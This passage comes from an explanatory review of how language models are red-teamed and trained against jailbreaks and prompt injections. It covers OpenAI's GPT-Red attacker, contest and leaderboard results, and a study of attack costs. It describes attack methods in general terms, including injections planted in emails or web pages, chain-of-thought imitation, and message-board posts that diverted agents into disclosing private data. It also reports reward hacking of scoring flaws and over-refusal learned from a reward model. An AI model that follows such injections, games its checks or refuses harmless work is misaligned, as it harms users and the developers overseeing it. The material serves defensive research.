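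The content judge, Phi-4, is not a reliable standard either. It was one of the seven models tested, it was given only the first 500 characters of each response, and it flagged much more harm than a non-expert did in a preliminary check. Most of the differences in the last column amount to a few responses out of 250, and Mistral's weakness is the only clear result there.

### When a filter supplies the reward

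Several of the co-training methods take their rewards from a safety classifier that a developer could also use as a filter. Self-RedTeam uses WildGuard. Wen and colleagues use another open classifier, Qwen3Guard, to decide both whether a response is harmful and whether the model should have refused. Training on these rewards moves the filter's judgement into the model, which then needs no separate classifier at run time and may apply what it learned to inputs that the filter can't read. But the model can also copy the classifier's mistakes, learning to give harmful answers that the classifier passes and to refuse harmless requests that it flags.

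OpenAI's work on rule-based rewards includes a clear case of a language model learning its reward model's error. The reward model, trained on human safety ratings, scored refusals of harmless requests too highly, and the language model trained with it became more prone to over-refusal. There is less direct evidence that language models learn to give the particular harmful answers a classifier wrongly accepts, although training rewards this in the same way. Wen and colleagues count responses that Qwen3Guard labels "controversial" as harmful, which should reduce missed harm but penalise more borderline answers.

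The attacker in co-training can exploit the classifier too. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) gives its attacker 0, ½ or 1 point depending on Qwen3Guard's verdict on the response. With this reward alone, the attacker could score well by eliciting unsafe text unrelated to the original request. The paper therefore rewards the attacker only if its prompt stays close enough to that request.

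When a model copies the mistakes of the judge that supplied its reward, that judge also becomes a weaker output filter. In the numerical example, at $\beta=0.1$ about 75% of responses are harmful, and the judge would catch almost none of them. A filter with different training data and different weaknesses would be a better choice.

### Relying less on one judge

Using several judges helps most when they make different mistakes. If three judges each miss 5% of harmful responses, a majority vote misses only 0.7% when their errors are independent, but still 5% when they all miss the same responses. Real judges seem to be closer to the second case. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges were sometimes almost unanimous and wrong, and on responses that all the other judges had misclassified, one judge was right only 17% of the time. Zhao and colleagues found majority voting unreliable against empty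 answers.

Choosing judges with opposite biases works better. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant built a panel of three that included one judge biased towards the first response and one towards the second. It was more robust than the other panels they tried, but apologies in the responses and the order of the responses still affected its verdicts. Asking the judge a different question may also help, as with the pairwise comparisons that Paulus and colleagues used in AdvGame.

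Some tasks can be rewarded without judging harm. When an agent faces a prompt injection, software can often check whether it sent a forbidden email and whether it finished the user's task, and an apology or a change of style would not affect the result. Jailbreaks have no equivalent check, because deciding whether a text would help someone do harm requires judgement.

Automatic checks can also have loopholes, and most evidence of them comes from coding and tool use. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in the scoring 0.6% of the time, while a version trained with reinforcement learning did so 13.9% of the time. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), penalising the cheating that researchers could detect during training cut the rate of cheating on a separate set of coding problems from 38% to 15%. For an agent, a check that looks only for sent emails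 would miss data leaked through a web address.

People can audit the judge. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains reasoning models with what it calls verifiable safety rewards, and one small model's score for resisting WildJailbreak attacks rose from 84% to 100%. GPT-4o still does some of the grading during training, so the researchers compared its grades with human ones. Audits can also correct test results. If a judge marks 60% of attacks as successful, and people find that only 40% of the flagged responses are actually harmful, a better estimate of the success rate is 24%.

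That correction deals only with false alarms. To find harmful responses that the judge misses, people have to read responses that it passed, and the best time to do so is during training. In the numerical example, one passed response in 51 is harmful at the start, so an auditor who reads 50 has a 63% chance of finding an error. At $\beta=0.1$, three in four are harmful, and reading five is almost certainly enough. This works because optimisation has made the error common on the training prompts. On other prompts the same error may still be rare, and an attacker could find it before an auditor does.

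## What developers report from production models

Most of the experiments so far used small open models, some of which started with hardly any defences. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have applied similar methods to their own products. Their reports show what adversarial training can do for a model that is already hard to attack, although each company chooses which tests to publish.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

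In July 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-Red, a model built to attack other models. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) call its training the largest safety training run ever documented. The run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models.

GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model. It learned by self-play against a varied group of defenders that were learning at the same time. Unlike Self-RedTeam's attacker, GPT-Red is separate from its defenders, and OpenAI keeps it internal so that the public never gets access to its skills. Each round of training works roughly as follows:

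1. Pick a defender and give it an ordinary task, such as answering a question from search results.
2. Choose one place where the attacker may write, such as the body of an email, and give it a goal, such as making the defender send a secret key to an outside address.
3. Let the attacker draft attacks and test them on the defender. It sometimes sees everything the defender did in response, and often how likely the defender was to produce each token.
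4. Check that the final attack obeys the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. Insert the attack and let the defender carry on with its task.
6. Score both models and update them.

The rules in step 4 come from a threat model, a description of what a realistic attacker could control. In a browsing task, GPT-Red can rewrite the text of a single website. In a coding task, it can edit a few local files, but never the user's configuration files. When the defender works from screenshots, GPT-Red gets an image generator and control of a fixed region of the page, such as a banner advertisement. Without such limits, it could win by rewriting the defender's tools, and the defender would learn nothing about real attacks. The limits also exclude some realistic attacks, since someone who controls several pages could spread an attack across them.

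OpenAI builds most of these environments from tasks it already uses to train its models' abilities, so when it teaches a model to do a new kind of work, it can also train the model to resist attacks on that work.

### Rewards for three kinds of attack

When an injection is hidden in an email or web page, GPT-Red earns a reward if the injection achieves its goal, and the defender earns one if it ignores the injection and finishes the user's task. If the defender ignores the injection but gives up on the task, neither earns a reward. The defender therefore can't win by refusing to work. The attacker also can't win just by causing confusion, which Paulus and colleagues objected was possible in zero-sum games.

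OpenAI also trains on what it calls direct prompt injections, in which a user's message tries to override the developer's instructions. These are more like the maths tutor jailbreak than an attack through a planted web page, because the attacker is the user. A typical developer instruction is never to reveal a PIN, and a short program can check whether the PIN appears in the response.

Such checks have loopholes. In one environment, the developer banned Unicode symbols and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The checker counted the reply as a violation, although few developers would intend such a ban to cover Chinese. Training on cases like this teaches the defender how the checker works but very little about security.

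For jailbreaks, a language model uses a rubric to rate how close the response comes to the most harmful possible answer. The attacker tries to raise this rating, and the defender tries to lower it. OpenAI rejects prompts in which the attacker supplies the harmful material and only asks for a translation or some other superficial change, because the response gives the attacker nothing new. It also rejects prompts that don't look like a plausible conversation. A flat refusal gives the defender the best possible rating, as it did in the proof of Theorem 1, so other parts of training have to discourage over-refusal.

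### Learning attackers and varied defenders

Wallace and colleagues compared three attackers in smaller experiments with direct injections. The first was a fixed model with a prompt, the second could also test its drafts on the defender, and the third learned through self-play. The learning attacker produced the most robust defender, and did so fastest. In AdvGame, by contrast, stopping the attacker from learning made little difference on most tests. The results may differ because OpenAI's defender was stronger to begin with, so a fixed attacker ran out of successful attacks sooner.

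Two learners can also cycle, as in the game with $u$ and $v$, if the attacker loses the ability to use earlier attacks while the defender loses its resistance to them. To check for this, the researchers tested attackers from each stage of training against defenders from every stage. Later attackers did better against nearly all defenders, including the early ones.

When trained against a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow class of attack, much as Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker had. The researchers therefore trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders with different strengths. Attacks that worked against one defender often failed against the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weakness.

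For the same number of queries, an attacker that revised its attack after each response also succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts, and the gap widened with more queries.

### Four headline figures

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that the company was already using reinforcement learning to find attacks on its browser agent in late 2025. OpenAI then trained several production models on attacks from precursors of GPT-Red. The finished GPT-Red wrote injections for training GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's weights were fixed by then, so although it had been co-trained, it was not co-trained with GPT-5.6.

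OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), gives four figures that measure different things. GPT-Red found a successful injection in 84% of the scenarios from a public competition held in late 2025, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13%. The target was GPT-5.1, so these numbers measure the attacker's strength and don't measure GPT-5.6's robustness. Part of the gap also exists because GPT-Red could test its drafts. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing, and much better when it could test.

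The other three figures concern direct injections, in which the attack is in the user's prompt rather than planted in an email or web page. On OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family, failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. This ratio doesn't show how often either model failed, since drops from 60% to 10% and from 0.6% to 0.1% would both be sixfold.

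One class of attack imitates the model's own chain of thought, so that the model treats the attacker's instructions as its own conclusions. It succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered this class, so the drop measures how well training can fix a weakness the developer already knows about.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, averaged over all attempts in environments that OpenAI had kept out of training. This is the most favourable of the figures, because GPT-Red had also supplied the training attacks. GPT-5.6 had learned to resist GPT-Red's methods, and a different attacker may use others. Even at this failure rate, if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, GPT-Red would succeed at least once in 200 attempts about 10% of the time.

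### Tests further from the training data

The paper and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) include less favourable results:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Relation to its training | Attack success |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | Same attacker, new environments | 0.05% |
| Human-written injections from the 2025 competition | Fixed attacks on older models | 0% |
| GPT-Red's new injections in a copy of the competition | Same attacker, new scenarios | Below 4% |
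| Direct injections that imitate the model's reasoning | Known class of attack | 4.1% |
| OpenAI's injections in search results and function calls | Known attacks | 9.0% |
| Strongest injections, and unfamiliar datasets and domains | Kept out of training | 11% to 50% |

For the last row, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's injections by how often they worked, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out from training one dataset from each kind of task and every task that involved an agent writing code. The stronger half is a harsh test because it contains the most successful attacks. Some test cases are also ambiguous or mislabelled, so no model could resist all of them. Even so, the range in that row is hundreds of times higher than 0.05%, and an attacker with an unfamiliar method would probably succeed at a rate closer to that range.

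The improvement over earlier models is still large. The injections in search results and function calls succeeded 57.7% of the time against GPT-5.1 and 30.3% against GPT-5.4, compared with 9.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that the training did not affect the model's ordinary abilities and that the gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests.

### Gemini and Claude

Google described similar training for Gemini in 2025. It generated indirect prompt injections with automated attacks, then fine-tuned the model to ignore them and continue with the user's request. Wallace and colleagues count this among earlier efforts that either prompted a model to attack or trained one to attack with narrow goals in a few environments.

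Anthropic trains Claude for browser use by planting prompt injections in simulated web pages and rewarding the model when it recognises them and doesn't comply. Wallace and colleagues cite Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of the common approach, which rewards a model for resisting attacks collected from human red-teamers, prompted models or real use. They argue that these sets of attacks are too small and let a model overfit. This was one reason OpenAI trained an attacker that can keep producing new attacks.

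In Anthropic's results, the kind of task seems to matter as much as the training. Automated injections succeeded about 17 times as often against Fable 5.1 in coding scenarios as against Opus 5 in computer-use scenarios. The comparison is rough because the models differ. Coding is plausibly harder to defend, since a coding agent has to act on much of the text it finds. An instruction in an error message to change a build script may be genuine, for example, and an agent that ignored all such instructions would get little done.

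### GPT-6 Astra and hidden instructions

OpenAI continued the GPT-Red approach with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the per-attempt success rate of indirect injections in the company's internal test fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, and that the rate for direct injections was 0.01%. These tests again come from GPT-Red, whose methods had shaped the model's training.

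Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, provided a benchmark less closely tied to OpenAI's own attacker. The benchmark used 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 competitions, with instructions hidden in material that agents read while coding, operating a computer or using other tools. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra. If attempts on the same scenario are independent, Astra's figure implies an average success rate of at least 0.6% per attempt, about three times the rate in OpenAI's internal test. The version of Astra that Gray Swan tested had safeguards enabled, so the model alone might have done worse.

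Another of OpenAI's tests found a much larger weakness in GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent doing a browsing task could find a simulated message board with posts, apparently from other agents, that encouraged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions in 52% of the samples in which it found the board. Astra never did, and the smaller GPT-6 Sol did so in 11%.

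OpenAI classes this as unwanted communication between agents rather than prompt injection, and it repeatedly revised the test to provoke the behaviour. But the posts meet the definition of an injection, because they were instructions in untrusted content that diverted an agent from its user's task. This is another case of mismatched generalisation. The model had been through the most extensive injection training anyone had reported and resisted nearly all of GPT-Red's attacks, but it was easy to divert once the instructions seemed to come from a fellow agent.

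### Jailbreaks that seek harmful help

GPT-5.6's progress on injections did not carry over to jailbreaks. OpenAI tested the model without filters against attackers that adapt over several turns, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls these results directional because the test is noisy and still changing. Still, the result is unsurprising, because GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks and long conversations, and the attacks it contributed to GPT-5.6's training were injections.

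For GPT-5.6, OpenAI had concentrated on improving its filters. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company then invested further in the model itself, using "new training techniques for model robustness". It gives few details of these techniques, but the system card makes clear that attacker models generated some of the training data. The table shows how often each model refused to give unsafe help on a fixed set of jailbreaks, again without filters:

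| Type of request | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cyberattacks | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

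The comparison exaggerates the improvement because GPT-Red and other attackers wrote these prompts to break earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. OpenAI also warns that some of the score of GPT-6 Luna, the smallest of the three GPT-6 models, may come from refusing more requests in general, including legitimate ones.

But memorising known attacks can't explain all of the gain, because half the prompts in each category came from an attacker that supplied no training data. On high-risk biology, Astra failed on 2.7% of all prompts, so even if every failure fell in the unfamiliar half, it refused about 95% of the prompts in that half. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of all prompts, so it can have refused at most 12% of the unfamiliar ones.

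Astra also improved against multi-turn attackers that differed considerably from those used in training. In that test, a model facing $n$ attacks succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Even on the fixed prompts, someone who drew ten at random from the cyberattack set would have about a 59% chance of finding at least one that worked on Astra, though one success would not be a universal jailbreak.

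On a separate set of biology requests, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe ones, compared with 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 97.8% of harmless requests, compared with 98.9% for Sol. Unsafe responses were therefore nearly 30 times rarer, while refusals of harmless requests doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. Small models trained with methods such as MixAT usually lost far more helpfulness when they became more robust, though they were measured on different tests.

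OpenAI also trained Astra with two refusal boundaries. The standard one allows many dual-use requests, and a stricter one refuses most of them. OpenAI applies the stricter boundary to accounts it considers high-risk. This partly addresses the problem in the lock example, because an account's history can affect how the model itself responds. It works only if the risk assessment is right, and a new account has little history to assess.

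### A lapse in GPT-6.2

Robustness in one model does not guarantee robustness in the next. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio describes tests it ran before the model's release in November. With the filters for biology switched off, an early version rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading screening. Comparable versions of earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra, had not shown this weakness.

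SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions of the model on November 6. The new version without filters refused every request on the benchmark. Versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so users would probably have been protected even if OpenAI had released the early version.

The repair took about as long as Anthropic's two-week update to its Fable 5 classifier, which weakens the argument that only filters can be fixed quickly. However, OpenAI made this repair before release and for a problem that one benchmark had exposed. The result also doesn't show whether the new version would resist the same requests when they are disguised.

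### Why injection may be easier to train against

Progress may be uneven because success is easier to measure in training against injection than in training against jailbreaks. Software can often check whether the agent finished the user's task, while jailbreak training depends on a judge and inherits its errors. A model can also resist jailbreaks by refusing more requests, so training can make it overcautious instead of better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

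The model also has more information in an injection attack than in the lock example, where the questions are identical. An agent's software labels which text came from the user and which came from a web page, so the model can learn to use the label to decide whether a sentence is an instruction or data, without guessing anyone's intentions. The label helps less when the user wants the agent to follow instructions it finds, such as a software setup guide.

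Direct injections help to separate these two explanations. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, as in a jailbreak, but a program can often check the result, as in a third-party injection. GPT-5.6 became very robust to direct injections, which suggests that whether the outcome can be checked matters more than whether the attacker is a third party. The comparison is imperfect because the messages still carry labels that rank the developer above the user.

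The amount of training is a simpler explanation. GPT-Red trained less on jailbreaks, and GPT-5.6 improved little against them. After OpenAI put more work into jailbreak training for Astra, the refusal rate on high-risk biology rose from 5.8% to 97.3%. That should not have happened, even on a fixed set of prompts, if jailbreaks were nearly impossible to train against. No developer has published a fair comparison, which would give both problems the same amount of training and then test the model against attackers it had not faced in training.

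## Tests by independent attackers

Most of the attacks in OpenAI's own tests came from GPT-Red, while outside attackers use other methods. The broadest outside test of published defences is the October 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, many of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections, choosing a method to suit each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

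### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Three kinds of attacker did most of the work:

- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacker model without safety training read the methods section of the defence's paper. It then had 32 sessions of five attempts for each request, or 160 attempts in all. It saw the response and a score after each attempt, and training updated its weights across sessions.
- **Automated search.** Gemini 2.5 Pro kept rewriting the most promising earlier attacks, with up to 800 queries to the target for each scenario.
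- **People.** More than 500 contestants competed for $20,000 in prizes.

The researchers made the usual assumption in security research that attackers know how a defence works and have plenty of computing power. For some defences, the score also used the probabilities that the target gave to particular words, which some commercial services don't reveal.

Three of the 12 defences rely on training the model. Circuit breakers failed against every reinforcement-learning attack on HarmBench. StruQ, which fine-tunes a model against prompt injection, failed in every case tested. The reported success rate of AgentDojo's static attacks against Meta-SecAlign was 2%, and the automated search raised it to 96%.

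Four other defences are detectors, filters that look for planted instructions. The table compares them with Meta-SecAlign on a set of AgentDojo scenarios. The last column gives the median number of queries before the first successful attack, excluding scenarios where the search never succeeded.

| Model and defence | Tasks completed | Static attack success | Adaptive search success | Median queries |
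|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | 56.7% | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 73.2% | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no added defence | 72.2% | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no added defence | 74.2% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Protect AI | 39.2% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PromptGuard | 72.2% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Model Armor | 58.8% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
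| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard | 39.2% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard resisted attacks best of the detectors, but Gemini completed barely half as many tasks with it as without it, so some of PIGuard's resistance may come from blocking harmless content. The attacker could also see each detector's confidence score, which would help it find text that scores low.

GPT-5 Mini resisted the search better than Meta-SecAlign, even though it had no added defence. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

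These figures are not a ranking of the defences, and Nasr and colleagues say they did not aim to produce one. They mostly kept each defence's original benchmark, and some benchmarks are easier for the attacker than others. For example, an attack on StruQ only had to make the model print a set phrase, while an attack on circuit breakers had to make it give harmful help.

### Why the trained defences failed

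Nasr and colleagues attribute the failures to training on attacks that were weak or prepared in advance. They cite image classifiers, which became robust only when attacks were optimised during training, and then only to the kinds of attack that the optimisation covered.

The study did not test whether such training works for language models. None of its three trained defences was co-trained with an attacker, and its 12 defences did not include methods that search over embeddings, such as CAT and MixAT. Co-trained defenders have been tested against outside attacks such as PAIR and GCG, but those were standard searches, mostly run by the defenders' own developers. An attacker who had read the paper on AdvGame and had 160 attempts per request might do much better than those searches.

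Among the 12, the closest case to a co-trained language model is a detector, Data Sentinel. It asks a language model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the suspect text, and flags the text if the model fails. Its developers had fine-tuned it with a min-max objective so that it would catch injections that adapt to it. The reinforcement-learning attacker still bypassed it every time. The attack kept the form of the task but redefined its terms, so that a model asked to judge the mood of a message instead judged whether it was spam. This is weak evidence about co-trained language models because it covers only one detector on two simple tasks. But it does show that a min-max objective gives little protection against a kind of attack that the search during training missed.

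Automated attacks can also miss weaknesses that people find. Nasr and colleagues compared people with the automated search on 29 scenarios that both attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, while each scenario had at least one person who succeeded. This comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario independently and the search ran only once. Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two.

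People may therefore still break a defence that survives an automated search. For example, the low success rates of TAP and genetic search against PIPETTE do not show how well it would resist human attackers in a contest.

### What a break costs

Nasr and colleagues judged defences by whether they could be broken, not by how hard they were to break. By that standard, Meta-SecAlign offers "essentially no protection". But the search needed a median of 37 queries to break it, compared with 14 for the model it was built from. Whether this difference matters depends on the resources each query takes and the risk that someone notices the attack.

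*Risk Under Pressure*, from June 2026, proposes measuring how much computation an attack takes. Locksmiths and cryptographers already judge security by the effort needed to break it, since a safe or a cipher only has to cost more to break than its contents are worth. The paper counts floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Passing $L$ tokens through a model with $N$ parameters takes about $2NL$ of them.

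Attacks that use the same number of attempts can require very different amounts of computation. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 4 trillion operations to write a 250-token response. One step of GCG tests 128 altered prompts and computes a gradient, counted in the paper as three more passes through the model. With 100-token prompts, the step takes about 210 trillion operations. PAIR falls in between because it also runs a second model to reword the request.

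For each attack, the researchers plot the share of requests broken, $\hat R$, against the average computation spent, $\bar C$, as the number of permitted steps $\lambda$ grows. Their main summary is the computation at which half of the requests have been broken:

$$C_{0.5}=\min_{\lambda}\big\{\bar C(\lambda)\;:\;\hat R(\lambda)\ge 0.5\big\}$$

The table gives this figure in trillions of operations, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets. The template attack picks at random from eight well-known jailbreak formats.

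| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tulu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, after DPO | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |
| Qwen3 4B | not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3 4B, with safety reinforcement learning | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

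The first three rows show one open model at successive stages of training. It was hardest to jailbreak after supervised fine-tuning, and both later stages made it easier to jailbreak. Those stages mainly served other purposes, so the results suggest that training can reduce robustness as a side effect, but they provide little evidence about adversarial training.

The last two rows are more relevant to whether rewards can make a model robust. Reinforcement learning for safety raised the cost of PAIR by 43% and of the templates by 16%, but it also made GCG nearly twice as successful. A developer who tested only with PAIR would have seen a clear improvement and missed the new weakness. Within a single model, the cost also varied by up to about five times between categories of harm.

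None of these costs would deter a determined attacker. Running GCG on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one GPU, or at most about three minutes per request. The measure leaves out the attacker's time and the risk of losing an account. It is more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether one is safe.

### A price in dollars

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, has estimated how much it costs in dollars to jailbreak commercial models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests, which took place in June and July 2026. FAR.AI collected 67 components of known jailbreaks, such as personas, encodings and scripted follow-up messages. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations by hand.

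The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Running every attack on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so each attack had to pass three rounds in a domain:

1. It had to work on at least half of eight requests.
2. It then had to work on at least half of 24 new ones.
3. It counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the domain's full set of 72.

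| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 at $24 for cyberattacks alone. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, had no universal jailbreaks.

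The $14,000 is a statistical lower limit on what an attacker would have to spend. None of the 1,000 random attacks succeeded, which is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, and the estimate assumes a rate near that maximum. It applies to someone who uses FAR.AI's tools and draws combinations at random.

An attacker who adapts could succeed with less effort than Timm and colleagues found. They left out every method that adjusts an attack in response to the target, because running one for each request would have been too expensive. They acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Their test is large and recent, but it is static, and Nasr and colleagues' results show how misleading static tests can be.

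The automatic grader also makes universal jailbreaks harder to detect. It rarely marked a failed attack as successful, but it missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks that people had identified. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and not count as universal. In biology, the grader missed a third of successes, so even an attack that worked on every request would fall short. The misses cannot be spread so evenly, though, because the red-teamer's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for an older model, Grok 4.3. The misses are also unlikely to explain the zero counts, because attacks on GPT-5.5 and an earlier Claude model rarely succeeded at all in preliminary runs.

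### Automated attacks on three Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), did use adaptive attacks, and it counted every success instead of looking for universal ones. It tested three of Anthropic's models with 7,826 harmful requests, which cover a much wider range than FAR.AI's, including misinformation, fraud and bad medical advice.

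An uncensored open model wrote the attacks and had access only to the target's text responses. A jailbreak counted only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the response harmful. All three Claude models were tested with TAP, a tree search that adapts to the target's responses, and PAP, which rewrites the request once to make it persuasive, without feedback.

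| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TAP success | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAP success | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both attacks together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that drew any response | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| TAP success, among attempts with a response | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| PAP success, among attempts with a response | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Static disguises such as codes and stock role-play formats rarely worked. Franco made nearly 47,000 such attempts on each of the two older models, succeeding 0.17% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. Most confirmed jailbreaks of those two models came from adaptive attacks, but nearly half of Fable 5.1's came from a single persuasive rewrite.

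The newest model, Fable 5.1, did worst overall, but Franco tested it some months after the others and with a newer attacker model, so better attacks could explain some of the gap. They would not explain why TAP's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% against Fable 5 to 5.5% against Fable 5.1, so the models probably do differ. The ranking also depends on how many judges' votes are needed to count an attack as successful. If two votes out of five were enough, Opus 4.8 would have the highest rate, though Fable 5 has the lowest under every rule.

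The models also failed on different subjects. Fable 5.1 gave harmful help in 45.6% of attempts involving psychological manipulation but only 1.2% of those involving cybersecurity, where Opus 4.8's rate was 9.2%. An average over all categories can hide improvement in some and decline in others.

The attack budgets were modest. TAP explored at most three levels of rewrites, and about half of its successes against Fable 5 came at the first level. Franco concludes that more steps would add little. That may be true for TAP, which seems to run out of new approaches quickly, but human participants in Nasr and colleagues' contest kept finding attacks that an automated search had missed.

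### Public contests

Gray Swan runs contests in which anyone can try to break a model for prize money. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) reports the account Gray Swan's chief executive gave of the first contest, held in September 2024. Contestants often broke open models from Chinese developers within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but skilled contestants could usually jailbreak them within about a day.

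Later contests targeted agents instead of chatbots. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025, which covered 22 models and allowed both direct attacks in the chat and injections hidden in untrusted data. Another contest later that year allowed only injections. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people competed in it for a $40,000 prize pool and made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models.

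An attack usually succeeded only if the agent took a specific harmful action, such as marking an important email as read, and gave no sign of it in its final message to the user. Contestants had more information than most real attackers, because they could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they needed. But they could plant text in only one place and could not follow up within the same attack.

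Contestants broke every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They broke Gemini in all 37 of the scenarios that counted and Opus in 13. Opus faced about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 324 per scenario. If every attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success, contestants would have broken Opus in about 30 scenarios. The successes were instead concentrated in a few places where Opus was weak, as in Anthropic's own tests.

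The attacks that did break Opus were unusually powerful. In a later test of whether attacks carry over between models, 44 of them were tried on the other models and worked 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models in that test, never worked on Opus. Training attacks collected from weak models may therefore include many that a strong model already resists.

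The contest also included Meta-SecAlign, the only entrant that researchers had built specifically to show that training can stop injections. Dziemian and colleagues group it with the open models, which they describe as generally less robust. Even with its training, it was less robust than the Claude and GPT models.

The success rate in a contest also depends on what contestants are trying to do. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, 28.8% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence and 43.7% succeeded with the Spotlighting defence. The prizes rewarded the shortest working attack, so people who had found one had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions. These repeat submissions probably explain the higher rate, rather than Spotlighting making the model weaker.

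Gray Swan now reuses attacks from its contests to test new models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical weapons. In November 2026 the figure was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

### Which tests included filters

A test of a commercial service usually measures the model and its filters together. The tests above differ in this respect:

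| Test | What the attackers faced |
|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, trained defences | The trained model alone |
| *Risk Under Pressure* | Open models alone |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Models with filters off, at the organisers' request |
| Timm and colleagues | Developers' commercial services, usually with filters |
| Franco | Models behind a hosted service, filter status unclear |
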